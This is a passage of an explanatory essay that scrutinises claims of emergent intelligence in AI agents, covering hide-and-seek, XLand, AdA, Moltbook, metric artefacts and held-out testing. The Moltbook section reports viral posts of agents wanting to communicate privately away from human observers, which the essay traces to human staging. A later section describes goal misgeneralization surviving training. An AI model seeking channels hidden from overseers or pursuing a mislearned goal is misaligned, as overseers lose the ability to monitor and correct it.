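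*OPEn* (Gan, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) tested ramp use more directly. A simulated rolling robot first explored a table of objects without any task, then had to use a ramp to escape from a fence. On a score that also rewards speed, the best exploring agent reached 0.125, an agent that had not explored reached 0.113, and humans reached 0.363. The difference between the two agents is well within the reported variation. The result shows that free play with ramps and boxes does not necessarily teach an agent what a ramp is for. It doesn't show what competition could have taught these agents, because they had not played hide-and-seek.

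### Clever Hans and Morgan's canon

Psychologists faced the same problem with animals. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was no fraud, and Hans could answer other people's questions too. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they did not know, and Hans nearly always failed. He also failed when he could not see the questioner. Pfungst found that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up, without realising it, when the count was right, and that Hans had learned to stop tapping when they moved.

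In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule for such cases, now called Morgan's canon, which advises against explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. Morgan had watched his dog Tony learn to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Tony had put his head through the railings in many places until he happened to lift it. To someone who hadn't seen this, the finished skill could look like an understanding of latches. Morgan later added that the canon does not rule out higher faculties where there is independent evidence for them.

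The canon is a rule about which explanation to test first. The simpler explanation may still be wrong, and with AI systems it can be unclear which explanation is simpler.

### Five rival explanations and how to test them

Before anyone calls an agent's behaviour planning, experimentation or cooperation, there are at least five more ordinary explanations to exclude.

| Rival explanation | Test | Expected result if the rival is right |
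|---|---|---|
| Direct reward | Remove the suspected part of the reward and retrain | The behaviour disappears |
| Imitation of training text | Pose the same problem in an unfamiliar form, or train a model without the relevant text | The behaviour disappears or becomes much worse |
| A hint in the task design | Remove the hint, or keep it where following it is useless | The behaviour stops without the hint, or continues where it is useless |
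| Chance | Repeat the whole run with fresh seeds | The behaviour rarely returns |
| Human steering | Fix the instructions in advance, record every message, and use operators who don't know the hoped-for result | The behaviour stops when the steering does |

The hide-and-seek agents make a fairly good case for emergent intelligence. They learned from no human text, and nobody guided them during a game. Chance is harder to dismiss, because Baker and colleagues used only three seeds. Even if a strategy appeared in all three runs, the 95% lower confidence bound on its probability of appearing in a new run would be 37%. The main weakness is that the lock, the ramps and the preparation time all hint at building. Researchers could remove these features one at a time and see which strategies still appear.

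Excluding all five would still not establish that the agents plan. To test for planning, a researcher could change the scene without retraining the agents, for instance by making the walls too high for any ramp. Hiders that drag the ramps away because they anticipate a break-in should then leave them alone, while hiders acting from habit would still move them. Moving the ramps could also mean that the hiders failed to notice the height of the walls, so the researcher would need to check that they can respond to wall height in other situations.

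Evaluators can test a claim of cooperation by changing how an agent's partner behaves. Two hiders that share a reward but act on their own observations can learn movements that fit together without either adjusting to the other. If one of them starts leaving a gap in the shelter, a cooperating partner should fill it. The developers of XLand thought they saw some of their agents experimenting, which means trying something to learn from the result. Experimentation should become rarer when the agent already has the information.

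### Moltbook

Human steering was the main issue with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in late January 2026. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, the harness from the App Store experiment. Within days, people shared screenshots of agents that discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and said they wanted to talk in private. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

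MIT Technology Review found that a person was behind a Moltbook post Karpathy had highlighted, about bots wanting spaces away from human observers (Sharma, *Moltbook hype fades as bot-only social network turns out be 'AI theatre'*). Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute checked the three most viral screenshots about private communication. He linked two of them to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist (ETV Bharat, *The Curious Case Of 'AI-Only' Social Platform Moltbook*, 2026).

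People picked out these posts because they were striking, so the selection reveals little about the rest of the site. Many posts also fall between the two extremes. Stewart described one such case to Fortune (2026), in which a person suggests the topic and an AI writes the text. Outsiders usually can't tell which case they are looking at. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a study of 61 days of the site's data, could not determine whether any given agent was autonomous, human-directed or human-operated.

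In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use posting times to distinguish autonomous agents from human-prompted ones. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, while prompts from a person at odd moments would make the intervals irregular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1.0 as human-influenced. Li then traced six viral themes to their first posts, none of which came from a clearly regular account.

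One of the six was a hint in the task design. Many agents wrote fondly about "my human", and the site's instruction file suggested that they share something they had helped their human with that day.

Li's test is ingenious but has serious problems. He did not know the true status of any account, and 82% of authors had posted too little to classify. The schedule also changed during his study. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) used archived copies of the instruction files to show that the interval between checks fell from four hours to 30 minutes on February 5. If an agent posted at every check, with a tenth of its intervals at four hours and the rest at half an hour, its mean interval would be 0.85 hours and its standard deviation 1.05 hours, which gives a coefficient of variation of about 1.2. Li's method would class that agent as human-influenced even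 if no human had intervened.

Irregular timing can also come from software. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest agents still active near the end of their 40-day study and found 99 of them irregular, although many acted far too fast for a person to be typing. Their figures include comments, while Li used only posts, so this doesn't refute his percentages, but it undermines the inference that irregular timing indicates a human. The prominent agent eudaemon_0 wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, nearly half of them within five seconds of the previous one. *Autoreflection* (2026) concludes that it was very probably automated. Yet it posted mostly about trust between agents, which was also the concern of the security tool it had the job of building for its user.

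Li used a 44-hour shutdown as a second test. Every agent needed new login credentials afterwards, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. Content hostile to humans fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% after it, which Li attributes to the loss of human effort. But the "my human" posts, which he attributes to the site's prompts, also fell by almost three quarters. A fad that was already fading would produce the same pattern. There is strong evidence that people staged some famous posts, but it does not strongly support the estimate that humans influenced over half the active accounts.

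In *On Moltbook*, Schneier (2026) relays a broader claim by Cobus Greyling, of the AI company Kore.ai, that nothing on the site happens without explicit human direction. That is true of setting up an agent, but nobody approves each comment from an account that posts every few seconds. An account can still be automated without being autonomous. In Li's data, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, nearly all of them on one day, and he concludes that one person was probably running them by script.

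Changes to the instruction files come closer to a test of hints. Around March 1, the site added an instruction not to post just because it had been a while, and posts per day fell by 48%. Another new instruction was to make replying to activity on their own posts the agents' first priority. Before the change, agents took part in 13.1% of the threads they had started, compared with 12.7% in the four days of data after it. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that explicit steps change behaviour while general advice doesn't, but other things on the site were changing too, and there was no comparison group of agents on the old instructions.

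Researchers disagree about whether anything like a society formed. *MoltNet* (2026) reports that agents responded strongly to social rewards and adopted their communities' norms but showed little reciprocity. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that agents barely adapted to feedback or to one another. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that agent communities share many statistical patterns with human ones. These patterns are weak evidence of social intelligence, because language models learn from human conversations and can produce some of the patterns simply by copying.

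A study of nearly five months of posts and comments suggests that people supplied much of the novelty. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) followed 30,076 active agents and found that individual agents' output became less varied over the weeks and slightly more like that of other agents, though a minority stayed novel. In interviews with 11 owners and a survey of 53, owners of the novel agents said they supplied distinctive material and revised it when the output narrowed. Intervening more often was not enough by itself. The study is observational, so owners who value novelty may differ in other ways, but it gives little support to the idea that the agents would have kept producing new things on their own.

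### How a metric can create a jump

For the third meaning of emergence, sudden appearance with scale, the rival explanation is often arithmetic. When one mistake ruins a job of 20 independent steps, the chance of finishing it is p²⁰, where p is the success rate per step. This climbs steeply as p approaches 1:

| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
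| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 67% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

A small rise in the success rate per step, from 0.90 to 0.98, takes the agent from usually failing the task to usually completing it. If researchers test only a few models, they may see one that nearly always fails and another that usually succeeds, with nothing in between.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made this argument about language models in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). A model's loss measures how little probability it gives to the correct next token, and it tends to fall smoothly as models grow. If the average loss per token is ℓ, the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is roughly e^(−Lℓ). For long answers, this chance stays close to zero as ℓ begins to fall, then climbs steeply as ℓ falls further. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct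 answers, many of the jumps became smooth curves. They also used larger test sets, because 100 questions are too few to distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from zero. In image-processing networks, they produced apparent jumps by choosing suitable metrics.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied that smooth metrics can also mislead. One of these metrics was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On four-option questions whose correct answers are evenly spread, a model that always gives the first option 100% scores 1.5 on average. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, which is half as high even though neither model's probabilities depend on the question.

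Du and colleagues define emergence by a model's loss instead of its size. They call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. On some tasks, they found that performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even on continuous metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes that changing the metric removes the jumps in performance. It cites tasks where they remain, such as modular arithmetic, and questions Schaeffer and colleagues' rule for what counts as a jump.

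Other researchers accept that the scores rise but question whether new abilities have appeared. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Lu and colleagues attribute the supposed new abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (a model's capacity to pick up a task from examples in its prompt).

The metric argument explains many jumps but probably not all of them. Even a jump it explains can matter, because someone who needs all 20 steps done is much better off with a 67% success rate than with 12%. But because the choice of metric can produce a jump, a steep curve alone is poor evidence of a new ability, and developers should report success per step alongside success on the whole task.

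The same effect can arise within a single training run. In hide-and-seek, the hiders' team gets the same penalty whether one hider is visible or three, so the hiders may earn no more reward by building a shelter with a small gap than by building none. They could improve steadily at moving boxes for millions of episodes before their reward suddenly rose.

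## What did the XLand tests show about "generally capable" agents?

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents trained on a single game, and their skills carried over poorly to new tasks. In 2021, DeepMind researchers instead trained agents on hundreds of thousands of games in XLand, a generated three-dimensional environment, and devised a way to measure how broad the agents' abilities were. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) reports an unusually large set of tests on tasks the agents had not trained on, which makes the claim in its title worth checking in detail.

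### Worlds, games and co-players

A task in XLand combines a world, a game and one or two co-players. The world is a landscape of floors at different heights, ramps, and movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. The game gives each player its own goal, and programs control the co-players. Every player can carry objects and has one gadget, which either freezes an object in place for five seconds or sends an object or another player back to its starting point.

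Goals use four relations (near, on, see and hold) between players, objects and coloured floors. These produce 212 basic conditions, which a goal joins with "and", "or" and "not". One of Stooke and colleagues' examples is:

An XLand goal might be to either hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it.

The agent earns one point for every time step in which its goal is true. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so an agent that achieves its goal after 300 steps and keeps it true scores 600. The agent sees a small first-person picture and a coded version of its own goal, but not its reward or the other players' goals, so it has to work out from the picture whether it has succeeded.

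### Five generations of training

Most randomly chosen tasks would be too easy or too hard to learn from, so the program first tests each task by running ten episodes with the agent and ten with a control that acts at random. It keeps the task if the agent usually beats the control but does not already score highly, and the control does badly. One possible setting rejects any task on which the agent scores more than 450 in any of its ten episodes. POET filters its obstacle courses similarly, but each POET walker specialises in one course, while an XLand agent has to handle all its tasks.

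The filter's thresholds also changed during training. DeepMind trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds, and compared them on validation tasks, which were separate from the training and test tasks. When one agent was clearly better than another, the program replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly altered the copy's thresholds.

The researchers repeated this process for five generations. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one, which also joined the pool of co-players. In the first two generations, agents earned reward for making their goal true, then false, then true again, which encouraged them to interfere with the world around them. Later generations trained on the ordinary reward. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation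 played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, across 200 billion steps.

### How the metric works

Raw scores are hard to compare across games. A perfect player might score 850 if the object it needs is nearby, but only 40 if finding it takes most of the episode, so an average would mostly reflect the games where high scores are possible. Stooke and colleagues compare agents in four steps.

1. For each game, they take the agent's average score across worlds, against the most difficult mixture of co-players available.
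2. They divide this by the score of the best mixture of already trained agents. A mixture chooses among several agents with fixed probabilities, and the best one is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither side could do better by changing its probabilities.
3. They sort the resulting percentages from lowest to highest and read off every percentile from 0 to 50. The 10th percentile, for example, is the score that the agent equals or exceeds on about 90% of games.
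4. They call one agent better than another only if it is at least as good at all 51 percentiles and strictly better at one or more.

Here is a made-up example with five games, where the 0th, 25th and 50th percentiles are simply the lowest, second-lowest and middle scores.

| Game | Best mixture | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cube | 800 | 480 (60%) | 800 (100%) |
| Hold a sphere | 700 | 350 (50%) | 700 (100%) |
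| Hide from an opponent | 400 | 200 (50%) | 0 (0%) |
| Capture a cube | 100 | 40 (40%) | 0 (0%) |
| Build a ramp | 50 | 15 (30%) | 0 (0%) |

The rule ranks agent A above agent B because A's three percentiles are 30%, 40% and 50%, while B's are all zero, even though B has the higher average raw score, 300 against 217. If B then learned to hide perfectly, its median would rise to 100%, above A's 50%, but its two lower percentiles would still be zero, so neither agent would rank above the other.

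The metric therefore favours agents without serious gaps over specialists. This is a reasonable way to define breadth, but it leaves many pairs of agents unranked. During training, the researchers used a looser version that compared agents only at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles.

The metric does not measure how much the games differ. If all five games in the example were slight variations on finding a cube, the same scores would give the same percentiles. Any claim to generality therefore depends on the choice of games.

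### The test tasks and the scores

The main test had 1,678 world-game pairs. The agent played each pair with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. One co-player never moved, one acted at random, and the rest were agents from earlier in the project, trained on simpler versions of the tasks. The researchers sampled evenly across games of different competitiveness and complexity, because simple random sampling would almost never have produced a fully competitive game. The program rejected any training world or game that matched one in the test, including games that differed only in the colours of their objects.

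The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand and kept them out of training. These included hide-and-seek, capture the flag and stopping a ball from rolling down a slope. Some put the agent in situations the task generator would produce very rarely or never.

| Measure | Final agent | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 95% | It scored at least one point on 95% of the test tasks |
| 10th percentile | 82% | On about 90% of games, it reached at least 82% of the comparison score |
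| Median | 112% | On about half the games, it reached at least 112% of the comparison score |
| Average on hand-written tasks | 585 out of 900 | It reached at least 65% of the best possible average |

"Participation" is less impressive than it sounds. An agent participates in a task if it gets any reward at all, and it earns one point if the goal is true for about an eighth of a second. Some goals, such as not being seen, may already be true when the episode starts. Participation across thousands of tasks therefore shows only that the agent got some reward at least once in each, and the result would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for an agent that moves at random.

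Stooke and colleagues also say that the agent participated in every test task that a human could do. They examined the tasks it failed and found that nearly all required it to make an uncooperative co-player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. In one other task, a physics bug had put the object out of reach. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers looked for reasons to exclude tasks only after seeing which ones the agent had failed. It would have been more convincing to have people attempt a random sample of the whole test.

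"Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents" states in its abstract that the agent scores reward in every humanly solvable "evaluation level". This claim holds only for the generated test. The agent never scored on six of the 42 hand-written tasks, and at least one of those was possible, because the agent learned it after further training.

The median can reach 112% because, on the test set, 100% represents the score of the best mixture from a fixed group of older agents, which a new agent can beat. If that mixture averaged 200 points on a game where a perfect player would score 800, then 112% would be 224 points, only 28% of the optimum. Because the comparison group is fixed, scores can be compared across generations. After two generations, participation was already 91%, but the 10th percentile was only 23% and the median 79%. Later generations mostly improved at games in which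 agents could already score some points.

Of the three results that measure how well the agent scored, only the average on the hand-written tasks has a fixed upper limit. No player can score more than 900, so an average of 585 is at least 65% of what a perfect player would achieve. The true figure is higher, because even a perfect player needs time to reach things. But the average mixes very different tasks, including one in which the agent scores by staying where it started. An average can also hide complete failures, as Stooke and colleagues point out when explaining why they use percentiles.

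### Did the adaptive tasks cause the improvement?

There is good evidence that the training method caused the agents' gains. When agents were trained for 20 billion steps in a setup similar to the third generation's, removing only the adaptive choice of tasks cut the 10th-percentile score by about 65%. Removing the competition between agents that adjusted the thresholds lowered it by about 20%. In a separate experiment with new agents, the full method reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps, while agents with neither adaptive tasks nor the special early reward learned nothing useful.

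The filter needs 20 trial episodes for every candidate task, so runs with the same number of training steps may use different amounts of compute. A 65% difference is still hard to attribute to extra compute. The researchers also checked whether the fifth generation was better simply because it had trained for longer. They trained the fourth generation for the same additional time, and the fifth still outperformed it.

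### Switching goals, building ramps and shuffling cubes

Stooke and colleagues present three episodes as examples of more general behaviour. In one, the agent could score in any of three ways. It picked up a black pyramid and looked for a way to take it to an orange floor. After about 2.5 seconds, a yellow sphere came into view, and the agent took the pyramid to it instead, which was another way to score.

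The agent's network continually estimates how many points each option would bring, so the researchers could see more than its movements. The estimate for the yellow sphere rose sharply when the sphere appeared, which is good evidence that the agent changed course because of what it saw. However, the designers had built the comparison of options into the network, so the switching was only partly emergent.

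In the second episode, the agent had to reach a purple pyramid on a higher floor in a world without a ramp, a kind of world that could not occur in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and climbed it. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or that it may disturb its surroundings when it has no better option. DeepMind's announcement includes several videos of agents reaching the pyramid in different ways, so the success was not a one-time accident.

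But the agent never scored on "Tool Use Climb 1", a hand-written task that also required it to use objects to reach a higher floor. It failed tasks that needed several ramps, too. Researchers could test whether the agent uses slabs because they help it climb by offering it slabs that are too short and seeing whether it still freezes them and tries to climb.

The third episode was a puzzle with three cubes. The agent had to get the black and yellow cubes near the purple one but not near each other, which is possible if the purple cube is in the middle. The agent moved the cubes around for about 50 seconds, happened on a correct arrangement and stopped.

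During this "experimentation", the agent seemed to recognise success. It stopped at the right moment without seeing its reward, and the researchers could tell from its network's activity, with at least 80% accuracy, whether it was in a rewarding state. There is much less evidence that it chose its moves in order to learn something, because random shuffling combined with a good sense of when to stop would look much the same.

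The researchers mostly describe these episodes cautiously, as "heuristic behaviours", meaning rough strategies that help in many situations without being ideal in any. DeepMind acknowledges in its announcement that the behaviours "often appear to be accidental", although they occur consistently, and that intention is hard to establish. But Stooke and colleagues also suggest that the agent is "confused" at the start of the cube puzzle, and describe it as "content" once it has found a way up to the purple pyramid. These words go well beyond what the measurements support.

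The XLand researchers also tested hide-and-seek on a larger scale. They saved 13 versions of the final agent at different stages of training and had every version play every other in 1,000 worlds. Later versions were better at both hiding and seeking, although the game itself was not part of training. However, the agents had already practised seeking, in games where their goal was to see the other player while that player pursued something other than hiding.

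### How far does the claim reach?

The results support the claim that the agent was broadly capable within XLand. It handled thousands of new combinations of landscapes, goals and opponents, and its score held up even at the 10th percentile, where an agent with only a collection of narrow skills would have scored poorly. It also adapted when the researchers replaced the goal partway through an episode, which never happened in training. In 500 simple tasks with this change, it did almost exactly as well as when it started with the new goal.

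All these tasks share one set of physical rules, one set of controls and one language of goals. Stooke and colleagues calculate that XLand allows more than 10³⁷ different two-player games, but these come from recombining four relations and a few coloured objects. A huge number of different tasks can still test the same skill. For example, a multiplication test could draw on about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers.

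The agent cannot receive a goal from outside this language, such as opening a door. The network takes in the goal as a grid of codes for the 212 conditions, although DeepMind's announcement mentions a "text description".

The agent's failures also tend to follow the limits of its training. In one hand-written task, a chasm separated the agent from its target, and the agent fell in and could not get out. The training worlds had no inescapable places, so it had never had a reason to avoid them. In another task, the agent had to lead a co-player to a particular floor. The co-player would follow it anywhere, but the agent never discovered this because it would have had to test how the co-player reacted.

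TechTalks' *Is DeepMind’s new reinforcement learning system a step toward general AI?* (2021) illustrates the usual weakness of game-playing agents with a system that plays StarCraft 2 at expert level but cannot play the similar Warcraft 3 at all. An equivalent test for an XLand agent would be a game with different physics and controls, and with goals that XLand's four relations cannot express. Stooke and colleagues tested only inside XLand, so their results do not show that the agent would avoid this weakness.

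### The case for the researchers

DeepMind's announcement limited its claim to XLand, describing the agents as "starting to be generally capable within this task space". Stooke and colleagues define general capability as failing completely on few tasks, being competent on many, and preferring breadth to narrow skill. The agents did well by that definition. But the paper's title leaves out the task space, and most people who hear of "generally capable agents" will not infer that limit.

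A better defence is that an agent with broad experience should learn new tasks faster, even if it cannot do them immediately. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the agent (continued its training) on individual hand-written tasks for 100 million steps, or about 30 minutes, and compared it with a new agent trained for the same time. The percentages below use 900 points as the upper limit.

| Agent | Average score |
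|---|---|
| New agent after 30 minutes of training | 9% |
| XLand agent without further training | 39% |
| XLand agent after 30 minutes of training | 77% |

The new agent failed completely on most of the tasks. The XLand agent improved on all of them and learned to lead the co-player to the right floor in the easier version of that task. This is strong evidence that its earlier training had taught it something reusable. Without further training, the XLand agent averaged 39% on these tasks, compared with at least 65% across all 42 hand-written tasks, which suggests that the researchers had not picked easy ones.

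The comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from the variety of the training. The XLand agent had already trained for 200 billion steps, 2,000 times as many as the new agent, and had learned to see, walk and pick things up. An agent that had spent as many steps on a few simple games might also have learned quickly. Because every new task was in XLand, the experiment measures transfer to harder tasks in a familiar world.

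### What AdA added

The 2021 agents had one attempt at each task and could not see their reward. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) studied what an agent could learn from several attempts. The paper's Adaptive Agent (AdA) kept its memory between attempts, while its network weights stayed fixed during the test.

XLand also had hidden rules, so agents had to explore. For instance, when certain objects meet, they may disappear and a new one may appear. In the task "Wrong Pair Disappears", the agent has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One pair of objects creates the cube when they meet, while another pair destroys the ingredients. The agent has to find out which pair is which, and the task resets after each attempt.

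AdA improved with further attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 new generated tasks. In "Wrong Pair Disappears", it first tried different combinations. Once it had found the right one, it collected the correct objects more and more efficiently. This is much better evidence of experimentation than the cube puzzle, because the agent's behaviour changed once it had the information it needed.

Another experiment tested this more directly by having a trained teacher control a successful first attempt while AdA watched from its own point of view. On tasks that needed one or two rules, AdA usually skipped the exploration afterward and triggered the right rule immediately. With three or more rules, it tended to remember only some of them and kept exploring. The demonstration should have made little difference if AdA had been shuffling objects out of habit.

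The comparison with people is less clear. Bauer and colleagues recruited 100 players, gave them 23 practice tasks, and then tested them on 30 hand-written tasks. Both AdA and the players improved over repeated attempts, and AdA improved at least as steeply on most tasks. The researchers say AdA adapts "as quickly as humans". That is fair if speed is measured in attempts, but AdA had already trained for 100 billion steps in this kind of world. Some players also complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

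The researchers had also used AdA's scores on the same hand-written tasks to choose its training settings. AdA did not train on these tasks, but they influenced which version of it was compared with the human players, so they were not fully held out. This probably favoured AdA a little, though nobody measured by how much.

AdA showed familiar limits in a task called "Spacer Tool", which required bringing two objects together even though lifting or touching either one destroyed it. People could work out that they had to push the objects with a third one, but AdA could not. Bauer and colleagues note that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Their results also confirmed the value of adaptive task selection, since two different methods both clearly outperformed random sampling.

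Later work has tried to build agents that work beyond a single generated world. DeepMind's SIMA 2, for example, builds on the pretrained model Gemini and acts in several virtual worlds. In NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, called it an interesting result and said that previous attempts to train systems to play multiple games had not succeeded. XLand's 700,000 games all share the same physics and controls, so XLand is an exception only if they count as separate games.

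## How can tasks be held out when tasks are generated automatically?

XLand's main test used worlds and games that the agent had never seen, but they came from the same program that generated its training tasks. This is common with generated tasks, because developers can produce as many new ones as they like by changing the random seed. Such tasks are technically held out, but they can resemble the training tasks so closely that a good score is poor evidence of transfer.

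### What a new seed can catch

Testing agents on new seeds is a good way to expose memorisation. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced a set of generated video games called Procgen, describes agents that always played a game's levels in the same order. In most of the games, they became competent at the first several levels, but tests on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

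A new seed changes only what the designers let the generator vary. As *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) explains, generated levels can look very different while sharing important structure. A habit that suits this structure will keep working on new seeds, even if the developers didn't want the agent to learn it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else in 1% of mazes, a corner-seeking mouse will succeed in about 99% of new mazes, and a test of 100 new mazes has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing none that would expose the mistake.

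Longer training on the same mazes may not help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the wrong goal can survive training if the share of levels that reveal it is no larger than the gap training allows between the agent's average score and the best possible average. For example, if scores run from 0 to 1 and training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, the agent may still have learned to head for the corner even if 1% of the mazes reveal that habit.

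### Degrees of separation

The table lists several ways evaluators can separate test tasks from training tasks, roughly in order of how much a success would show.

| Test task | Example for an agent that practised Minesweeper | What a success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New instance | A new board of the same size | The agent may have habits that suit only this generator |
| Harder instance | A larger board with more mines | Its methods may work only in Minesweeper |
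| New game | A different logic puzzle | It may be good only at logic |
| New kind of ability | Planning a farm's crops | It may rely on controls and feedback that the games share |
| New environment | Shopping on a website | The underlying model may already know the site |
| Task written after the model's training data ended | A game published last month | The game may closely resemble older ones |
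| Private task | An unpublished game that the developers have never seen | The private games may all be alike |

The table ranks separations by the strength of the evidence, not by difficulty, so a task lower in the table can be easier than one above it. Unlike the other separations, dates and secrecy limit what the model and its developers could have seen without making a task different in kind. Keeping a Minesweeper board secret doesn't make it a new game, so a demanding test combines secrecy with a new game or environment.

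A 2020 Procgen competition held out tasks on a small scale. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that the organisers used 16 public games and created four more for the evaluation. A learning method tuned to the public games could therefore do badly on the new ones.

### What a language model may already know

XLand's agents were trained only in XLand, so the researchers could check every test game against the training games. This check is much harder for an agent built on a large language model, because the model learned from an enormous collection of text before the experiment began. That text may include a game's rules, strategy guides and source code, or even the test tasks and their answers. The presence of test material in a model's training data is called contamination.

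A "held-out" game may be new to the self-improvement process but familiar to the model. Minesweeper, Minecraft, chess and Go all appear in the studies below, and people have written about all four at length. Some test tasks are also public, and many generators, including Procgen, have public code. A model trained after that code was released could have learned how the generator builds its levels.

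Comparing the same model before and after self-improvement removes part of the problem, because any knowledge in its weights was there from the start. But the process may mainly have prompted the model to use what it already knew. For example, an agent that loses several chess games and then writes a chess program has improved, but it didn't have to discover how chess programs work. This hardly matters to a user, but it is important when judging a claim that the agent can learn an unfamiliar subject from experience.

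Evaluators can look for prior knowledge of a game by changing a familiar rule. In Minesweeper, a number normally counts the mines in the eight surrounding squares. If the new rule counts only the four squares that share an edge with it, an agent that works from the rules can adapt, while one that relies on remembered patterns will mark the wrong squares. The altered game may also be harder, because each number covers fewer squares. Evaluators could measure the difference in difficulty by running a simple solving program on both versions.

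A model cannot have memorised the answer to a task created after its training data ended, but this protection lasts only until developers train the next model on newer text. Tasks kept private can remain held out for longer, but developers who see their score on them after every change can keep the changes that raise it, and so end up using the test to choose the final agent.

### SelfImprove-Bench

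In November 2026, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, tested how far the gains of self-improving agents carry over from the tasks that produced them. The weights of the underlying model stayed fixed. Agents changed themselves by one of three methods:

- ACE maintains a written playbook of advice.
- AHE revises the agent's prompt, tools and harness.
- HyperAgents uses an improver that can edit the agent's whole code repository.

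The researchers sorted six games by the main ability each requires. In the planning games, the agent chooses crops to grow (Farm) or builds a deck of cards to fight with (Combat). The reasoning games are Sweepmine, a version of Minesweeper, and Hero, a text adventure whose rules the agent must infer from examples. The exploring games are MC, a Minecraft task in a web browser, and Astray, in which the agent guides a ball through a maze.

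An agent played one training task at a time and revised itself after each, using its score and a record of its actions. It had no access to the test tasks. The researchers defined five levels, G0 to G4. At G0, the agent replayed an earlier training task, and the researchers compared the result with its first attempt. At the other levels, they compared the final agent with the original one on the same test tasks.

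| Level | Test task | Comparisons in which the score rose |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | The same task again, later in training | 10 of 18 |
| G1 | New instance at the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | Harder instance of the same game | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | Another game that needs the same ability | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | A game that needs a different ability | 5 of 8 |

The 18 comparisons cover each of the three methods on each of the six games. For G4, Xu and colleagues report results only for HyperAgents, in eight combinations of training game and test game.

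Gains on new instances were common, so the agents were not just memorising answers. The evidence for broader transfer is much weaker. If self-improvement had no effect and scores moved at random, about nine of 18 would rise, and nine did for G3. Five rises out of eight is also unremarkable, since chance alone would produce at least five 36% of the time. These comparisons aren't fully independent, and counting rises ignores how large the changes were, but the results give little reason to expect that practice at one game will help with another.

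Some individual gains were large. HyperAgents raised its score on new Combat instances from 0.597 to 1.433, and on harder ones from 0.233 to 1.314. Both HyperAgents and AHE had written programs that search for the best way to play a fight, and such programs can handle fights the agent has never seen. Varied practice also helped. When HyperAgents trained repeatedly on a single Combat instance, it reached only 0.772 on new instances and 0.507 on harder ones.

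Transfer between games sometimes depended on the direction. All three methods did better at Sweepmine after practising Hero, but worse at Hero after practising Sweepmine. HyperAgents did slightly better at Farm after practising Combat (1.191) than after practising Farm itself (1.179). Practising Farm also helped it more with both reasoning games than practising those games did. This may be because the agent picked up general working habits, such as checking its output before submitting it, that have little to do with planning or reasoning.

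In eight of the 18 replay comparisons, the agent did worse on a task it had already attempted, even after revising itself. On MC, AHE's replay scores fell while its scores on new tasks rose from 0.505 to 0.720, so a test that used only new tasks would have missed the loss.

### When little headroom is left

Xu and colleagues express each change as a share of the possible improvement:

index = (new score − old score) / (reference score − old score).

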